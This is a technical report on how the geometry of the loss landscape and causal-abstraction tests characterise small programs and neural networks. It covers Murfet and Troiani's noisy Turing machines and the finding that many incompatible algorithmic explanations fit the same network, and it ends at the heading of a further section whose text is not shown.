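In the task detectA, the tape holds a string of As and Bs and is otherwise blank. The machine starts on the first letter in the state "reject", and it should end in the state "accept" if the string contains at least one A. Murfet and Troiani give two machines that do this, which this report nicknames the "keeper" and the "eraser".

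| Symbol read | State | Keeper: write, next state, move | Eraser: write, next state, move |
|---|---|---|---|
| blank | reject | blank, reject, stay | B, reject, right |
| blank | accept | blank, accept, stay | blank, accept, left |
| A | reject | A, accept, stay | blank, accept, left |
| A | accept | A, accept, stay | blank, accept, left |
| B | reject | B, reject, right | blank, reject, right |
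| B | accept | B, accept, stay | blank, accept, left |

The keeper moves right past any Bs, stops at the first A and leaves the string intact. The eraser also moves right, but it erases every letter it visits, and when it finds an A, it moves left for ever. A sampling algorithm found the eraser in an earlier project on learning programs from examples.

### A continuous space of programs

A table of instructions can change only in discrete steps, so it has no loss landscape. Murfet and Troiani create one by making the code noisy, replacing each instruction with a probability distribution. For example, the keeper's row for A and "reject" might have "accept" as its next state with probability 0.99 and "reject" with probability 0.01. Exact programs are the corners of the space of noisy programs. Each row allows two wrong symbols, one wrong state and two wrong moves, so the six rows give 30 directions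 in which a program can become noisy. The coordinate w_i is the probability of the i-th of these errors.

A second machine, the simulator, runs the code. It is a simplified universal Turing machine that can run any program with these symbols and states. In each cycle, it compares all six rows with the current symbol and state, copies the instructions from the matching row and carries them out. If misreadings make two rows match, the simulator uses the later one. If no row matches, the state doesn't change.

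Whenever the simulator needs an uncertain value, it recomputes that value from new, independent readings of the code. If six comparisons need the state after the first step, the simulator computes that state six times, so a misreading can spoil one comparison without affecting the other five.

The loss is low where the outputs stay correct. Murfet and Troiani use a polynomial, H(w), the average over inputs of the squared probability of a wrong final state. Near a correct program, H and the loss gap K differ by no more than constant factors, so they have the same LLC. This depends on the small amount of randomness they mix into every prediction so that no answer has probability zero. Without it, K would grow in proportion to the probability of a wrong answer instead of its square, and every LLC below would double.

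### Counting the misreadings that matter

An error pattern (Murfet and Troiani call it an error syndrome) lists which readings go wrong during a run and what the simulator reads instead. To try one out, the researcher intervenes by making one reading return a wrong value, keeping the program and the input fixed, and observes the final state. The interventional criterion starts from the same idea, but activation patching overwrites an intermediate value of the run, while an error pattern changes what the simulator reads from part of the program.

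The influence function A^i(x) counts the single errors of type i that flip the output on input x. For example, the simulator could misread the next state as "reject" when it uses the keeper's row for A and "reject". Murfet and Troiani run the machines for two steps. On the string BA, the keeper passes the B in the first step and uses this row in the second, so one misreading there wrongly makes the final state "reject".

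On the string A, the keeper uses the row in the first step and compares the resulting state six times in the second. Suppose a misreading makes the row for A and "reject" match when it shouldn't. That row's instruction is to accept. The row for A and "accept" then matches correctly and has the same instruction, so the answer is still right. The other single errors of this type don't change the answer either. The influence function is therefore 1 on BA and 0 on the other strings of one or two letters.

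These counts determine the curvature of H. When all the w_i are small, the probability of a wrong answer on x is approximately the sum of w_i A^i(x) over all 30 misreadings. Squaring this sum and averaging over the inputs gives

H(w) ≈ Σ_i Σ_j w_i w_j E[A^i(x) A^j(x)],

where E is the average over inputs. The second derivative of H in directions i and j is therefore 2E[A^i(x) A^j(x)]. The table of all these second derivatives is the Hessian. A direction has curvature if one error of that type can flip some answer, and two directions interact if they harm the same inputs. Higher derivatives depend in a similar way on patterns with several errors.

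### The keeper's thirty directions

Murfet and Troiani count all the single errors for the keeper on six equally likely strings. Only six of the 30 misreadings can flip an answer on their own:

| Row of the keeper | Misread as | A | B | AB | BA | AA | BB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| blank, reject | next state accept | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, reject | next state reject | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
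| A, accept | next state reject | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B, reject | next state accept | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B, reject | stay | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B, reject | move left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The other 24 errors have no effect on their own, often because the keeper never reaches the row or never looks again at the square it has written on. Three of the six that do have an effect, the two wrong moves and the misreading in the row for A and "reject", harm only BA. The counts for these three are multiples of one another, so the six errors produce four independent patterns of harm. After a suitable change of coordinates, H is curved in only four of the 30 directions.

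Each of the two missing directions combines changes whose effects cancel. In the first, raising the probability of "stay" by δ while lowering the probability of the misreading in the row for A and "reject" by 2δ leaves the error on BA unchanged to first order. In the second, the probability of "move left" rises by δ and that of the misreading falls by δ. But the exact keeper has zero probability of every misreading, so both changes would require a negative probability. Murfet and Troiani point out that these directions lead outside the space of noisy programs, although they still find the trade-offs informative about the machine.

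Let u be the probability of the misreading in the row for A and "reject", and v the probability of "stay". If all other entries are exact, H is approximately (u + 2v)²/6. Because u and v cannot be negative, the region where H is below ε is a small triangle of area 1.5ε, so the LLC, λ, is 1. If they could take either sign, λ would be 1/2, as in the model with the duplicated parameter. Counting the curved directions of the Hessian also gives 1/2, which is the wrong LLC here.

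### Comparing the two machines

Murfet and Troiani publish the eraser's counts in only one direction, the misreading of the next state in the row for A and "reject". These counts match the keeper's, and in both machines H is approximately w²/6 along this direction and λ is 1/2. This is the only pair of programs for which the paper computes both geometries, and the two agree in the one direction it checks.

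The comparison is small enough to finish by hand. The rest of it, worked out below under the same rules, is not a published result.

To second order, the machines still match. Six of the eraser's misreadings can each flip an answer on their own, and their counts differ from the keeper's in two places. First, after an early A, the row that matters is the one for blank and "accept", because the eraser has moved on to a blank square. Second, the wrong "stay" in the row for B and "reject" has a count of 1 on BA instead of 2, because the eraser has already erased the B that would cause an error in the keeper. Relabelling one direction and rescaling another removes both differences, so the eraser also has four curved directions, 24 misreadings that have no effect as single errors, and two cancelling changes.

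The LLC also depends on combinations of errors. Since probabilities can't be negative, the effects of harmful combinations can't cancel, so H is of order ε or less only if every such combination has a probability of order √ε or less. Each of the six misreadings that are harmful on their own must therefore be that rare. Each contributes 1/2 to λ, for a total of 3 in either machine.

In the keeper, every other harmful combination includes a wrong next state in the row for blank and "accept" or the row for B and "accept", along with errors in the row for A and "reject". Making the two wrong next states rare makes all of these combinations rare with the smallest increase in λ, which is another 1. The keeper's λ is therefore 4, with multiplicity 1.

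The eraser's remaining combinations pair a wrong next state in one of two rows (A and "accept", or B and "accept") with a wrong move in the row for A and "reject". Making either the two wrong states or the two wrong moves rare adds 1 to λ, and so does any intermediate choice. Such a tie adds a logarithm, as in the example a²b². The eraser's λ is also 4, but its multiplicity is 2.

The volume of good programs thus shrinks as ε⁴ around the keeper and as ε⁴ log(1/ε) around the eraser, so their germs differ even though their LLCs are equal. Two algorithms that compute the same function can have different geometry, and in this case the LLC alone would not distinguish them.

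An interchange intervention separates the machines much more directly. Suppose each machine runs on the string A, and after the first step we replace its state with "reject", the state it would have on the string B. The keeper is still on the A, so it reads it again and accepts. The eraser has wiped the A and moved to a blank square, so it rejects. The interventional criterion therefore distinguishes the machines even under the most natural pairing, state with state.

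Single-error counts don't describe this test, because a swapped state affects all seven later uses of that state (six comparisons and the rule that keeps the old state when no row matches), while a single error affects only one.

### Error correction

Majority voting is a simpler example of how programs that compute the same function can differ in λ. Suppose a program depends on one entry of its code, which the simulator misreads with probability w, and a misreading flips the answer. The loss gap then grows as w², so λ is 1/2. A second program runs the whole calculation three times and takes a majority vote. It fails only if at least two readings go wrong, which happens with probability about 3w². Its loss gap grows as w⁴, so λ is 1/4. With w at 1%, the first program fails once in 100 runs and the second about three times in 10,000.

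Murfet made this argument in a 2024 post, *Simple versus Short*, which grew into the paper. The post concludes that two codes of equal length and accuracy can receive different weight in Bayesian inference if only one corrects errors. The argument is general and does not include computing the geometry of two complete machines.

The paper's version covers many entries at once. Choose a set of d possible misreadings and treat the rest of the code as exact. If the program still gives the right answer on every input whenever at most C of these errors occur in a run, then

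λ ≤ d / (2(C+1)).

This is because a wrong answer then requires at least C+1 errors, so its probability has no terms below degree C+1. H averages the square of this probability, so it has no terms below degree 2(C+1). With C = 0, the bound is d/2, the usual maximum.

The restriction to a chosen set is essential because no program that runs for a fixed number of steps can correct every error. An error in writing the final state leaves no time for a correction. The bound uses the LLC of the restricted model. Murfet and Troiani also caution that building a correction mechanism into a machine uses more of its code, and whether this lowers the LLC depends on which entries are noisy.

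The keeper illustrates how loose the bound can be. It corrects any one error from its set of 24 harmless misreadings, but not every pair. On the string A, for example, it fails if the simulator misreads the symbol to write as B and then misreads the next state in the row for B and "accept". For this set, d = 24 and C = 1, so λ is at most 6, but the hand count above gives an actual λ of 1.

An upper bound on one program's LLC cannot alone show that it is lower than another's. The comparison also requires a value or a lower bound for the second program's LLC, as in the voting example.

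### Separate branches

Some programs sort their inputs into two groups and then handle each group in a separate branch with its own rows. An error in one branch's rows can't affect inputs handled by the other. If i is a misreading in one branch and j a misreading in the other, then on every input either A^i(x) or A^j(x) is zero, so their product is zero, and so is the second derivative in directions i and j. When the directions are ordered by branch, the Hessian has blocks of zeros between the two branches. The rows that do the sorting can interact with both branches.

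A small version of this pattern appears in the keeper. A wrong next state in the row for A and "accept" affects only strings that begin with A, and the other five harmful misreadings affect only strings that begin with B. The second derivative for this misreading paired with any of the other five is therefore zero.

The zeros in the Hessian are visible only if the coordinates are the entries of the program. A change of coordinates that mixes the branches can fill them in, and any Hessian can be diagonalised, even when the program has no branches. Germs are compared up to such changes, so the block pattern is not a property of the germ alone. To read a program's structure from its Hessian, one has to decide which parts of the program to keep apart.

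### A pair with different LLCs

Waring (2021), in *Geometric Perspectives on Program Synthesis and Semantics*, computes different LLCs for two solutions to the same task. The machine shifts a string to the left by the number of places given by a counter and fills the gap with As. The string has an unknown first letter, A or B, followed by two As, and the counter is 0 or 2. The task is to end with A as the first letter. One solution sets the counter to 2, which pushes the unknown letter off the string. The other sets the unknown letter to A.

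Waring finds an LLC of 1/6 for the solution that shifts and 1/2 for a solution that sets the letter, so with enough data Bayesian inference would favour shifting. (The thesis prints the underlying polynomial in two forms, and the other form would give 1/4 instead of 1/6. Both values are below 1/2.)

But the task has only one input string. When Waring adds a second string, which ends in B, shifting by two places brings that B to the front and gives the wrong answer. So the two solutions compute the same function on the original task, but not when the second string is included.

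Waring also bounds the LLC of detectA by counting instructions that don't matter. In a version with more steps and longer strings, 18 of the keeper's 30 directions can vary freely without changing any answer. At most 12 directions matter, so λ is at most 6. The bound from error correction is also 6, but the match is a coincidence, because that bound concerns a restricted model with 24 directions.

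### Structural Bayesianism

Bayesian inference produces a probability distribution over parameters, called the posterior, in which a region's probability depends on how many of its parameters fit the data. If two programs both answer every input correctly, the ratio of the probabilities of their regions eventually grows as n^(λ₂−λ₁), where n is the number of examples and λ₁ is the smaller LLC. The majority vote's LLC is 1/4 smaller than the single calculation's, so with 10,000 examples the ratio is about ten, times a constant, in favour of the majority vote. Murfet and Troiani use the term structural Bayesianism for the view that the posterior reflects the internal structure of programs, and can therefore give one structure more probability than another when their predictions are equally good.

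The keeper and the eraser have the same LLC, so the preference between them comes from the multiplicity. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, give the relevant expansion, in which data from a model with multiplicity m has a cost of

nL + λ log n − (m−1) log log n,

up to a bounded random term, where L is the average loss of the best parameters. The eraser's advantage therefore grows only as log n. It doubles between a thousand and a million examples, and constant factors could easily hide it.

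That paper also connects the LLC with program length. The Solomonoff distribution is an idealised way of predicting data that gives more weight to shorter programs. Troiani and Murfet prove that the code length it assigns to the data is at most the expression above plus a constant. The constant includes the length of the model's description, and λ sets how fast the rest of the bound grows. Since this is only an upper bound, a low LLC guarantees a short code, but the code can also be short when the LLC is high.

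These results support the claim that the posterior can depend on internal structure, but it is less clear whether it usually does. Murfet and Troiani expect typical programs to be highly degenerate in ways that reflect how they work. Their evidence consists of examples, and they acknowledge that nobody has a general formal definition of a program's internal structure against which to test this. *Simple versus Short* adds that the relation between Bayesian inference and neural network training is not understood, so training need not produce the programs to which the posterior gives more weight.

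### The choice of simulator

Murfet and Troiani think the geometry depends not only on the program but also on how the simulator executes the code and where errors can enter, and they doubt that any choice of these could be canonical. Their example is a simulator with subroutines that recognise part of a program, look up the result in a built-in table and skip the computation. Any structure inside the skipped part disappears from the geometry. If such a simulator recognised both the keeper and the eraser and looked up their answers, the fact that one of them wipes the tape would not affect the geometry.

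Less contrived changes also affect the counts. The keeper's count for a wrong "stay" on BA is 2 partly because the simulator continues comparing rows after it finds a match, so a later false match can overwrite the right instruction. If the simulator stopped at the first match, the count would be 1.

This resembles the weight stored as θ or θ³, where changing the encoding altered the LLC without changing any activation. Murfet and Troiani reply that internal structure belongs to the running system, not to the table of instructions, so we should expect a different simulator to reveal different structure. They also point out that if programs are made continuous in an arbitrary way, small changes in the code generally have no precise connection to meaningful changes in the computation. Their construction has such a connection because every derivative corresponds to a count of error patterns.

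The length of the shortest program also depends on the choice of universal machine, but changing the machine alters the length by at most a constant. Murfet and Troiani know of no comparable theorem for the geometry, and say it is unclear what such a theorem could state.

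## One network, many valid causal explanations

The programs for the keeper and the eraser are written out in full, so we know which algorithm each machine follows. A trained network has no such table, so researchers propose an algorithm, look for it inside the network, and accept it if it passes certain causal tests. If several incompatible algorithms can pass the same tests, the tests don't determine the network's mechanism, and it is unclear what it would mean for two networks to share one.

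### An exhaustive search

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in networks small enough to search almost completely. Their first network computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two binary inputs is 1, and makes no errors. It has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output.

Méloux and colleagues tried both of the usual ways to explain a network's behaviour. One is to find a circuit, a subset of the neurons and connections that reproduces the behaviour by itself, and then work out what its parts compute. The other is to start with an algorithm and then look for neurons that play the roles of its variables.

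The circuit-first search ran every possible circuit as a separate network, with everything else deleted, and kept the 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. It then tried to label each neuron in these circuits with a logic gate. A label is valid if some cutoff divides the neuron's activations into 0s and 1s that match the gate, given the labels of the neurons that feed into it. On average, a circuit had 535.8 valid sets of labels, which makes 45,543 explanations in total.

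For the algorithm-first order, they took only two XOR formulas and used interchange interventions to test assignments of the intermediate gates to groups of neurons. After dropping redundant versions, they found 159 assignments with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, including some for each formula. In another XOR network of the same size, they tested all 56 formulas that use up to three levels of AND, OR and negation. Four formulas passed, with 12 assignments in total.

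### What the counts include

Some of these explanations disagree less than the totals suggest. Two of the four formulas that passed are

(NOT (A AND B)) AND (A OR B) and NOT ((A AND B) OR NOT (A OR B)).

The two formulas use the same neurons but negate each other's labels. A neuron that stands for "A AND B" in one formula stands for "NOT (A AND B)" in the other, so both formulas predict the same output after every swap. In causal abstraction terms, they are bijective translations of each other, and the interventional criterion gives no reason to count them as two mechanisms.

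A circuit passes if it computes XOR with the rest of the network removed. This shows that the circuit is sufficient, but not that the intact network relies on it alone. Several sufficient circuits may also operate together, much as both units of the split network carried the input.

Other explanations do conflict, as in one circuit in the second network that has 24 valid sets of labels. In half of them, one first-layer neuron computes NAND (0 only if both inputs are 1) and another computes NOR (1 only if both inputs are 0). A second-layer neuron takes both as input. With the same cutoff, it could be negating the NAND neuron and ignoring the NOR neuron, or it could be 1 only when both neurons are 0. These two labels disagree only when NAND is 0 and NOR is 1. No input produces this state, because both inputs would have to be 1 and 0 at once, so the labelling test can't distinguish the two labels.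 An interchange intervention can produce it by running the network on (1, 1) and inserting the NOR neuron's value from (0, 0).

The labelling test is weaker than the interventional criterion because it uses only states that occur in ordinary runs. The 159 assignments had to pass interchange interventions, so this explanation doesn't apply to them.

### Larger networks and other training conditions

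Méloux and colleagues repeated the search while varying the width of the two hidden layers. As the width increased from two to five, the median number of circuit-first explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of algorithm-first assignments rose from 8 to 3,700. The circuit counts are lower bounds because the researchers skipped circuits that kept 70% or more of the network. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one valid assignment, and none had exactly one labelled circuit.

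Making a network compute several gates at once reduced the counts, presumably because it had fewer parts to spare for each gate. The counts stopped falling at about four gates. Training to a much lower loss slightly reduced the number of algorithms that passed, but not the number of assignments per algorithm.

Adding noise to the training inputs reduced the average number of circuits from 52.3 to 28.6 but raised the number of interpretations per circuit from 2,270 to 16,400. The number of algorithm-first assignments barely changed (9.86 without noise and 9.89 with it). Showing some inputs more often than others produced more circuits with fewer interpretations each, again with no detectable effect on the assignments. Even untrained networks that happened to compute a gate had several explanations.

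Searching a large network exhaustively for valid circuits is impossible, but searching part of it can show that no valid circuit is unique. In one experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 128 neurons, followed by several layers of three, learned to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s. Its small final part had 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit in the earlier part can continue through any of these, so the whole network has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209.

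Choosing the simplest explanation did not single out one candidate in these experiments, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different account. They also consider the view that uniqueness is unnecessary. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which posit different underlying entities and make the same predictions. Someone who only wants to predict or control one network can likewise accept several explanations of it. This view is less useful for comparing two networks, which requires knowing whether a difference between two explanations reflects a difference between the networks.

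### Every algorithm fits every network

The XOR searches assigned gates to neurons as they stand. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the alignment map can be any invertible function of a layer's activations, however complicated. They prove that every algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of every network that solves the task, as far as interchange interventions can tell. The theorem has five conditions:

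- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could list them one after another, as with texts or digital images.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- In every layer, for each possible output, there is some activation that leads to it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to give every variable of the algorithm its own neuron, in a suitable order, with one to spare in each layer.
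- The network gives the right answer on every input.

The second condition is less restrictive than it sounds. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer (the standard architecture for language models) with random weights satisfies it with probability 1, if it computes with unlimited precision. They also ran 1.28 million inputs through a small trained network and found no two that produced the same activations. The third condition can fail in language models with large vocabularies, although they cite evidence that it seldom does.

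The proof builds the map one layer at a time. Only countably many activation states can occur in a layer, but a single coordinate can take uncountably many values, so the map can give every state a serial number and write a version of that number into each coordinate. Each coordinate then identifies the entire input. In hierarchical equality, the task with two pairs of shapes, the first coordinate can stand for Y1 (whether the left pair matches) and the second for Y2 (whether the right pair matches). This works even if the network itself compares nothing, because anyone with the serial number can look up the input and compare the shapes.

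Suppose the base input has serial number 17 and the source has 42. Swapping Y2 leaves 17 in the first coordinate and puts 42 in the second, while the spare coordinate still holds 17. No input produces this combination, so we can choose which activation the map converts it back into. The serial numbers determine the algorithm's output after the swap. If that output is True, we choose an activation from which the rest of the network also outputs True. The third condition guarantees that one exists. Small enough changes to that activation leave the network's output the same, so uncountably many activations work, and each mixed combination can have its own.

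The patched network now agrees with the algorithm every time, but the agreement comes from answers stored in the map. Sutter and colleagues describe this as a form of extreme overfitting. The construction requires complete knowledge of both the network and the algorithm, and the theorem doesn't imply that anyone could learn such a map from a limited sample.

### Maps learned from data

Sutter and colleagues show experimentally that researchers can often learn such a map anyway. They compared three kinds: one that leaves the neurons as they are, a linear one (a rotation or reflection), and a nonlinear one (an invertible neural network whose size they could vary).

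They trained a network with three hidden layers of 16 neurons on hierarchical equality, using lists of four numbers in place of shapes. Under the linear map, accuracy for the obvious algorithm was high in the early layers and dropped in the third, but under the nonlinear map it was almost perfect in every layer. A researcher who used only the linear map might conclude that the network stops keeping Y1 and Y2 apart in the third layer. The most complex maps also exceeded 80% on a network with random weights, where guessing would score about 50%. As training went on, simpler maps reached higher scores.

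One algorithm copies the first list and then computes the answer in a single step, and its accuracy stayed near 50% under all three maps. A suitable map should exist according to the theorem, so the researchers looked into why the search had failed. With only 1,000 training examples, the nonlinear map scored over 99% on those examples, but with 1.28 million it didn't get above 55% even on its own training data. The map was probably too small to store the answers. A search can therefore fail because of the limits of the map rather than those of the network.

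The next experiment used Pythia, a family of openly available language models, and a task called indirect object identification. Given a text such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm uses one intermediate variable to record whether the giver is the first or the second person mentioned, then answers with the other name.

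Only the two larger of the four model sizes tested (160 and 410 million parameters) learn this task. Yet with a nonlinear map, interchange intervention accuracy was 100% for randomly initialised models of every size. The theorem doesn't cover these untrained models because they can't do the task, so this result is purely experimental. In the largest model, which begins to succeed at around training step 3,000, an eight-layer map had nearly perfect accuracy at every stage of training. Maps of one or two layers became perfect only later. The linear map came close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and its accuracy roughly followed the model's own performance.

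In these tests, the training and test sentences differed but contained the same names. When Sutter and colleagues used separate sets of names, even complex maps failed on the random model. On the trained model, the nonlinear map remained perfect and the linear map scored reasonably well. This is the clearest sign in the experiments that the trained model contains something the random one lacks, a difference the original test did not detect.

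### What follows for identity

Suppose two networks compute the same function and both meet the theorem's conditions. With unrestricted maps, any algorithm for the task that fits inside both is a causal abstraction of both, so they have the same mechanism under the interventional criterion. They also share every rival mechanism. Meeting the criterion therefore shows only that the two networks compute the same function, which we already knew without examining their internals.

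Researchers who limit the maps may miss variables that a network encodes in a complicated way, but without limits they can find any algorithm they like. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. The available replies all add some restriction.

#### Linear maps only

The proof needs a map that can send each mixed combination to any chosen point, and linear maps can't do that. The best evidence for the restriction to linear maps comes from networks that Sutter and colleagues had trained to use a known algorithm. The task has three pairs of lists, and P, Q and R stand for whether the first, second and third pair match. The right answer is (P AND Q) OR (Q AND R), which equals Q AND (P OR R). One algorithm computes (P AND Q) and then (Q AND R), and joins them with OR. The other computes Q and (P OR R), and joins them with AND.

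The researchers trained one network to use the first algorithm and another to use the second. In the second layer, linear maps gave the correct algorithm a nearly perfect score in both networks, while the wrong one scored about 75% in the first network and 65% in the second. Nonlinear maps gave both algorithms nearly perfect scores in both networks, so only the linear maps distinguished the algorithm each network had been trained to use from the other one.

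Restricting the maps to linear ones assumes that networks encode information linearly, and there is evidence against the simplest form of this assumption. Studies that Sutter and colleagues cite found that some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. A linear map can isolate the plane that contains a circle, but it can't turn the position around the circle into a single coordinate. A test that assumes linear encoding also can't show that the encoding is linear. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear hypothesis because the scores of linear maps follow the model's performance, but they say they can't formalize this intuition. They also note that linear maps sometimes score higher than the model, so these maps may learn part of the task too.

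Linear maps can also mislead in the other ways described earlier. They can pick up the inert features from *Parasite Features*, and a linear change of hidden basis makes the solo and split networks the same.

#### Counting the complexity of the map

Researchers could penalise complex maps instead of banning them. Complexity was also a problem for probes, the small models that researchers train to read a variable off a network's activations, because a powerful probe may learn to compute the variable itself instead of reading it. Proposed remedies included testing whether the probe can memorise arbitrary labels, plotting its accuracy against its complexity, and measuring how many bits it takes to describe the probe. Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers never agreed on one.

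For two networks, the natural criterion would compare their whole curves across map sizes. The random and trained versions of the largest Pythia model both reach 100% with a large enough map, but they differ when the map is small. The curves still depend on which family of maps the researcher chose and how well the maps were trained. In one run on a random model, the loss stayed flat from about step 4,000 to step 6,000 and then fell suddenly. Anyone who had stopped at step 5,000 would have concluded that a map of this size doesn't work. Among five separately trained versions of the 410-million-parameter model, one had learned the task but no map worked on it, which the paper attributes to insufficient tuning.

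Testing on new names is an easier way to penalise stored answers, since a map can't store answers about names that weren't in its training data. But researchers still have to choose which parts of the test data should be new, because testing on new sentences with old names didn't expose the random model.

#### Many interventions at once

Requiring the algorithm to match under more interventions doesn't help when maps are unrestricted, because the theorem already covers simultaneous swaps of several variables with values from different sources. It does help when researchers fix the alignment and the list of candidates before they start.

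Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) work out this case in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*. They start with all the candidate models that fit the observed behaviour, and score each intervention by how far it departs from the observed input. They repeatedly run an intervention on which the remaining candidates disagree, and discard those that predicted the wrong outcome. They stop when the remaining candidates agree on every permitted intervention whose score is within a chosen limit. If the true model was among the original candidates, the remaining ones also agree with it on all these interventions, including those that nobody ran.

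The surviving candidates can differ internally, but they must belong to the same class, which contains all the candidates that give the same answers within the limit. If each intervention has a yes-or-no outcome and there are C classes, any method needs at least log₂ C interventions in the worst case, or ten for a thousand classes. Ordinary observation can't replace these interventions if the candidates differ only in states that never occur naturally, like the impossible combination of NAND and NOR above.

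Their experiments use images of three handwritten digits, each in a colour between green and red. The correct answer depends on the second digit if the first is below 5, and on the third otherwise. It is 1 if that digit is at least 5. In the observed images, large digits are close to red and small ones close to green, so a network can find the answer from either shape or colour. Ordinary image networks trained on 60,000 such images made no errors on new ones. On images in which the researchers had edited one digit, the networks' answers differed from the shape-based ones 26% of the time.

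For the main test, Khanzadeh and colleagues built networks with a known unit for each digit and asked how each unit responds to shape and colour. Certifying agreement at a cost limit of 0.5 took an average of 13.6 edits per image, at about an eighth of the total cost of random testing. The certificate was correct in all 1,728 runs where the true model was on the list.

The procedure can fail without warning when the true model is not among the candidates. In three of the networks, the first digit reached the output by a separate route, so changing its designated unit had no effect, although every candidate predicted that it would. Because the candidates agreed, testing this prediction could not help the procedure choose between them. At a cost limit of 1, 97% of the runs that allowed changes to this unit ended with a worthless certificate. Twenty extra random interventions, which also test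 predictions shared by all the candidates, exposed 69% of these certificates.

The method doesn't remove the dilemma, because it starts from known units and, as Khanzadeh and colleagues acknowledge, a network with distributed representations would first need a learned alignment.

### Comparing networks without naming an algorithm

Sun and Toneva accept that a network can fit many algorithms and that many networks can fit the same algorithm. They therefore compare whole families of implementations. They start from the opening section's definition of equivalence, under which every network that implements one interpretation also implements the other, and turn it into a distance.

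For a given architecture, task and class of permitted alignments, the implementations of an interpretation are all the ways of setting the architecture's internal functions for which some permitted alignment makes the interpretation accurate, up to a stated error. The distance between two implementations is the difference between their internal values on the task. The distance between two interpretations is the Hausdorff distance between their sets of implementations, which is the largest distance from any member of either set to the nearest member of the other. If the implementations were points on a line, with one set at 0, 1 and 2 and the other at 0, 1 and 5, the distance would be 3, because the point at 5 is 3 away from the nearest point in the first set, which is 2. Two interpretations are ε-equivalent if their distance is below ε.

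The theorem about unrestricted maps also applies to this definition. If every alignment is allowed, rival algorithms have the same implementations and the distance between them is zero. Sun and Toneva discuss this case, and their definition is informative only for a restricted class of alignments.

Nobody can list all the implementations of an unknown interpretation, so the practical test described earlier, which they call Congruity, samples a few. In each round it makes a variant of each network and checks whether the first network's activations are at least as close to those of its own variant as to those of the second network, and does the same starting from the second network. Each "yes" counts 1. If s is the total after n rounds, the score is

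1 − |s/n − 1|.

If the two networks have the same interpretation, their own variants should be closer only about half the time, so s/n is near 1 and the score is near 1. If their own variants are always closer, s/n is 2 and the score is 0. With 34 yeses in 20 rounds, s/n is 1.7 and the score is 0.3. Two networks are close if a linear transformation can turn each one's activations into the other's with little error, so the score still depends on a linear assumption.

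#### The guarantees

Sun and Toneva prove bounds that connect the similarity of activations, which they can measure, with the distance between interpretations, which they can't. Write D for the distance between the interpretations and r for the difference between the two networks' activations. The upper bound is

D ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + r + 2ω + δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ.

κ₁ and κ₂ are the diameters of the two sets of implementations, where a set's diameter is the largest distance between any two of its members. The other terms allow for imperfections. Δ limits how much the two networks' outputs differ, δ₁ and δ₂ measure how far each network's layers depart from a linear relation with its output, and ω measures how much of the relevant internal detail is missing from the activations.

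The bound is looser when the diameters are larger. If each set has a diameter of 3, the bound guarantees only that two networks have interpretations within 6 of each other, even if their activations are identical and there are no imperfections. A high-level algorithm that very different networks can implement has a large diameter, so similar activations are weak evidence of equivalence at that level.

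The lower bound works in the opposite direction. If the interpretations are ε-equivalent, then

ε ≥ (r − δ₁ − δ₂ − Δ) / (L + 1),

where L says how strongly a small change in the network's components can change its activations. With r = 5, imperfections that add up to 1, and L = 1, ε must be at least 2. Large differences in activations therefore rule out close equivalence, unless the activations are very sensitive or the imperfections are large.

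A third result is that the algorithm's comparisons should usually detect when two interpretations differ. The exceptions are when variants of the same network have very different activations, and when a network with one interpretation happens to have activations close to those of a network with the other.

#### Results on language models

After the test on hand-written permutation detectors, Sun and Toneva compared GPT-2 and Pythia models, ranging from 85 million to about 2.9 billion parameters, on indirect object identification. Earlier circuit studies had found that GPT-2's small and medium versions use the same circuit, and that Pythia models of all sizes share a different one. Congruity gave the same grouping, with average scores of 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If the scores are right, researchers could study Pythia-160M and apply the results to Pythia-2.8B.

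But the two families also differ in architecture and training data, and the models that share a mechanism here are the ones in the same family. The experiment therefore can't show whether the score detects mechanism or these other differences. Two of the Pythia models also each scored higher than expected against one of the GPT-2 models, and the paper gives no firm explanation.

Sun and Toneva also compared two tasks within GPT-2: predicting the next word of ordinary text, and naming a word's part of speech after a few examples. The score over all words was 0.48. It was significantly higher for predicting closing brackets and quotation marks and sentence-ending punctuation, which they expected to depend mostly on grammar. For articles and prepositions, which depend more on meaning, the score was indistinguishable from the average.

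Measuring congruity requires knowing which of a network's components matter, though not what they compute, because the method makes variants by changing the other components. Sun and Toneva took this information from published circuits for indirect object identification, but for the part-of-speech task they first had to find a circuit in GPT-2 themselves. The XOR network had 85 sufficient circuits, so a component outside one circuit may belong to another. Someone therefore has to check that the changes leave the mechanism unchanged before relying on the variants.

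### One germ for each network

Researchers can apply the geometric criterion without training an alignment map or choosing among the 45,702 explanations of the first XOR network. Once they fix the loss, the data and the parametrisation, the network has one loss gap around its trained weights, and therefore one germ and one LLC. Relabelling a neuron from AND to NAND changes neither. But the germ doesn't identify an algorithm, so researchers can't use it to determine which of the rival formulas the network uses, or whether that question has an answer.

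A single answer can also be uninformative, as a short calculation (not a published result) shows for XOR. Without noise there are four inputs, so the behavioural loss is the average of four squared changes in output. The network has 18 connection weights. If small changes to its parameters can move the four outputs independently, the four output changes can serve as coordinates, so the loss gap is a sum of four squares, up to a constant factor, and λ is 2. All XOR networks of the same design that meet this condition therefore have equal germs, whichever gates they use. With noisy inputs, the loss depends on the outputs at many more points, and the germs can differ.

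## Networks that add numbers on a clock face

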